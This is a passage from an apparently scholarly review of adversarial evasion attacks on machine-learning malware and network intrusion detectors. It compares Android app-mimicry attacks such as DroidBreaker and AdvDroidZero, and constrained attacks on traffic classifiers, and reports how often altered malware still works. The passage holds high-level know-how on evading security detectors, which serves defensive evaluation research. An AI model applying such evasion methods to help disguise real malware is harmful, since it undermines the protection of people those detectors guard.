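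Edits that alter many features at once also remove most of the guarantee that capped weights provide. If each weight is capped at 0.5, an edit that alters 1,195 features could in principle lower a linear score by almost 600. For a useful guarantee on each edit, a designer must limit the combined weight of the features that one edit can change.

How mimicry compares with the worst case can depend on the unit used to measure changes. Pasting a genuine email into a spam message is one edit, but it may change a hundred word features, so a limit of 20 features would forbid it while a limit of one edit would allow it. A fair comparison on real objects should therefore give both attacks the same limit on edits.

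### Android attacks put to a stricter test

Pierazzi and colleagues added parts of legitimate apps to malicious ones, and every altered app they managed to build evaded the standard or secured SVM it targeted. They checked that these apps would install and start. In 2026 Scano and colleagues reran the published code on 100 malicious apps and applied a stricter test, comparing what each app did before and after the change.

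The code built only four altered apps for the standard SVM and none for the secured one, and none of the four worked. With one fault repaired, it built all 100, but when Scano and colleagues ran 50 of them, none worked. After a second repair, all 50 ran, but only 32 behaved as before according to the paper's table, or 38 according to its text. The original study had shown that apps with evading features could be built and started, which is weaker evidence than showing that the malware still works.

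Scano and colleagues' own attack, DroidBreaker, did much better. In their sample, 46 of 50 altered apps passed the stricter test, and two of the four that failed also broke when rebuilt without any changes. DroidBreaker evaded the standard SVM by changing 1.0 features on average and the secured SVM by changing 6.2. A worst-case attack that could change features freely needed the same number of changes, so it overstated the damage very little on these detectors.

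The repaired version of the older attack needed 20.7 and 26.6 features. An evaluator with only that attack would have concluded that real apps were much harder to disguise than their feature vectors. The difference came from the attack's side effects, and a better attack removed it. A failed attack on real files, like a failed search over feature vectors, may show only that the attack was poor.

The attacks differed even more in how much content they added. DroidBreaker increased an app's size by 0.17% on average and altered 8.6 of its components, while the older attack increased it by 23.87% and altered 913.5.

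Success rates also need to account for broken apps. AdvDroidZero, an attack that queries the detector, got 84% of apps past Drebin within 40 queries, but only 56% of its altered apps still worked. Scano and colleagues multiplied the two rates and estimated its real success rate at just under half. Multiplying them assumes that apps that evade detection break as often as the others.

### Network traffic

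The gap looks larger for network intrusion detectors. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a common benchmark of connection records. They then discarded altered records that broke basic rules. For example, a record can have only one protocol, and that protocol must support its service. Up to 80.3% of an attack's records were invalid. Discarding them reduced the damage by 52% to more than 99% for most of the attacks.

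These figures probably exaggerate how much the rules protect the detector. Grini and colleagues applied the rules after the attacks had finished, so they discarded most results from attacks that ignored the rules. An attacker who searched only among valid records might find many more that work. But a record that passes the rules may still not match any possible traffic, and the researchers did not generate traffic to check.

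Later papers state this limit more openly. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) changes only features that an attacker can control, but acknowledges that this is not enough. Its altered records may contain fractions of a packet or a total size that contradicts the average packet length, and the traffic they describe may no longer carry out the attack. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat their altered records as evidence of a weakness in the model and do not claim that an attacker could send matching traffic.

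*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) goes further and states that success rates measured on features systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve in practice. The Android results show that this is not true of every detector, since DroidBreaker matched the free worst-case attack. Whether it is true for network traffic depends on how well attackers can search within the rules, and a filter applied afterwards does not measure that.

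The same problem affects guarantees. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues that a robustness certificate should cover the features an attacker can control rather than the whole feature vector. This avoids guarding against impossible changes, but the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker can indirectly alter a feature that the designer assumed was fixed.
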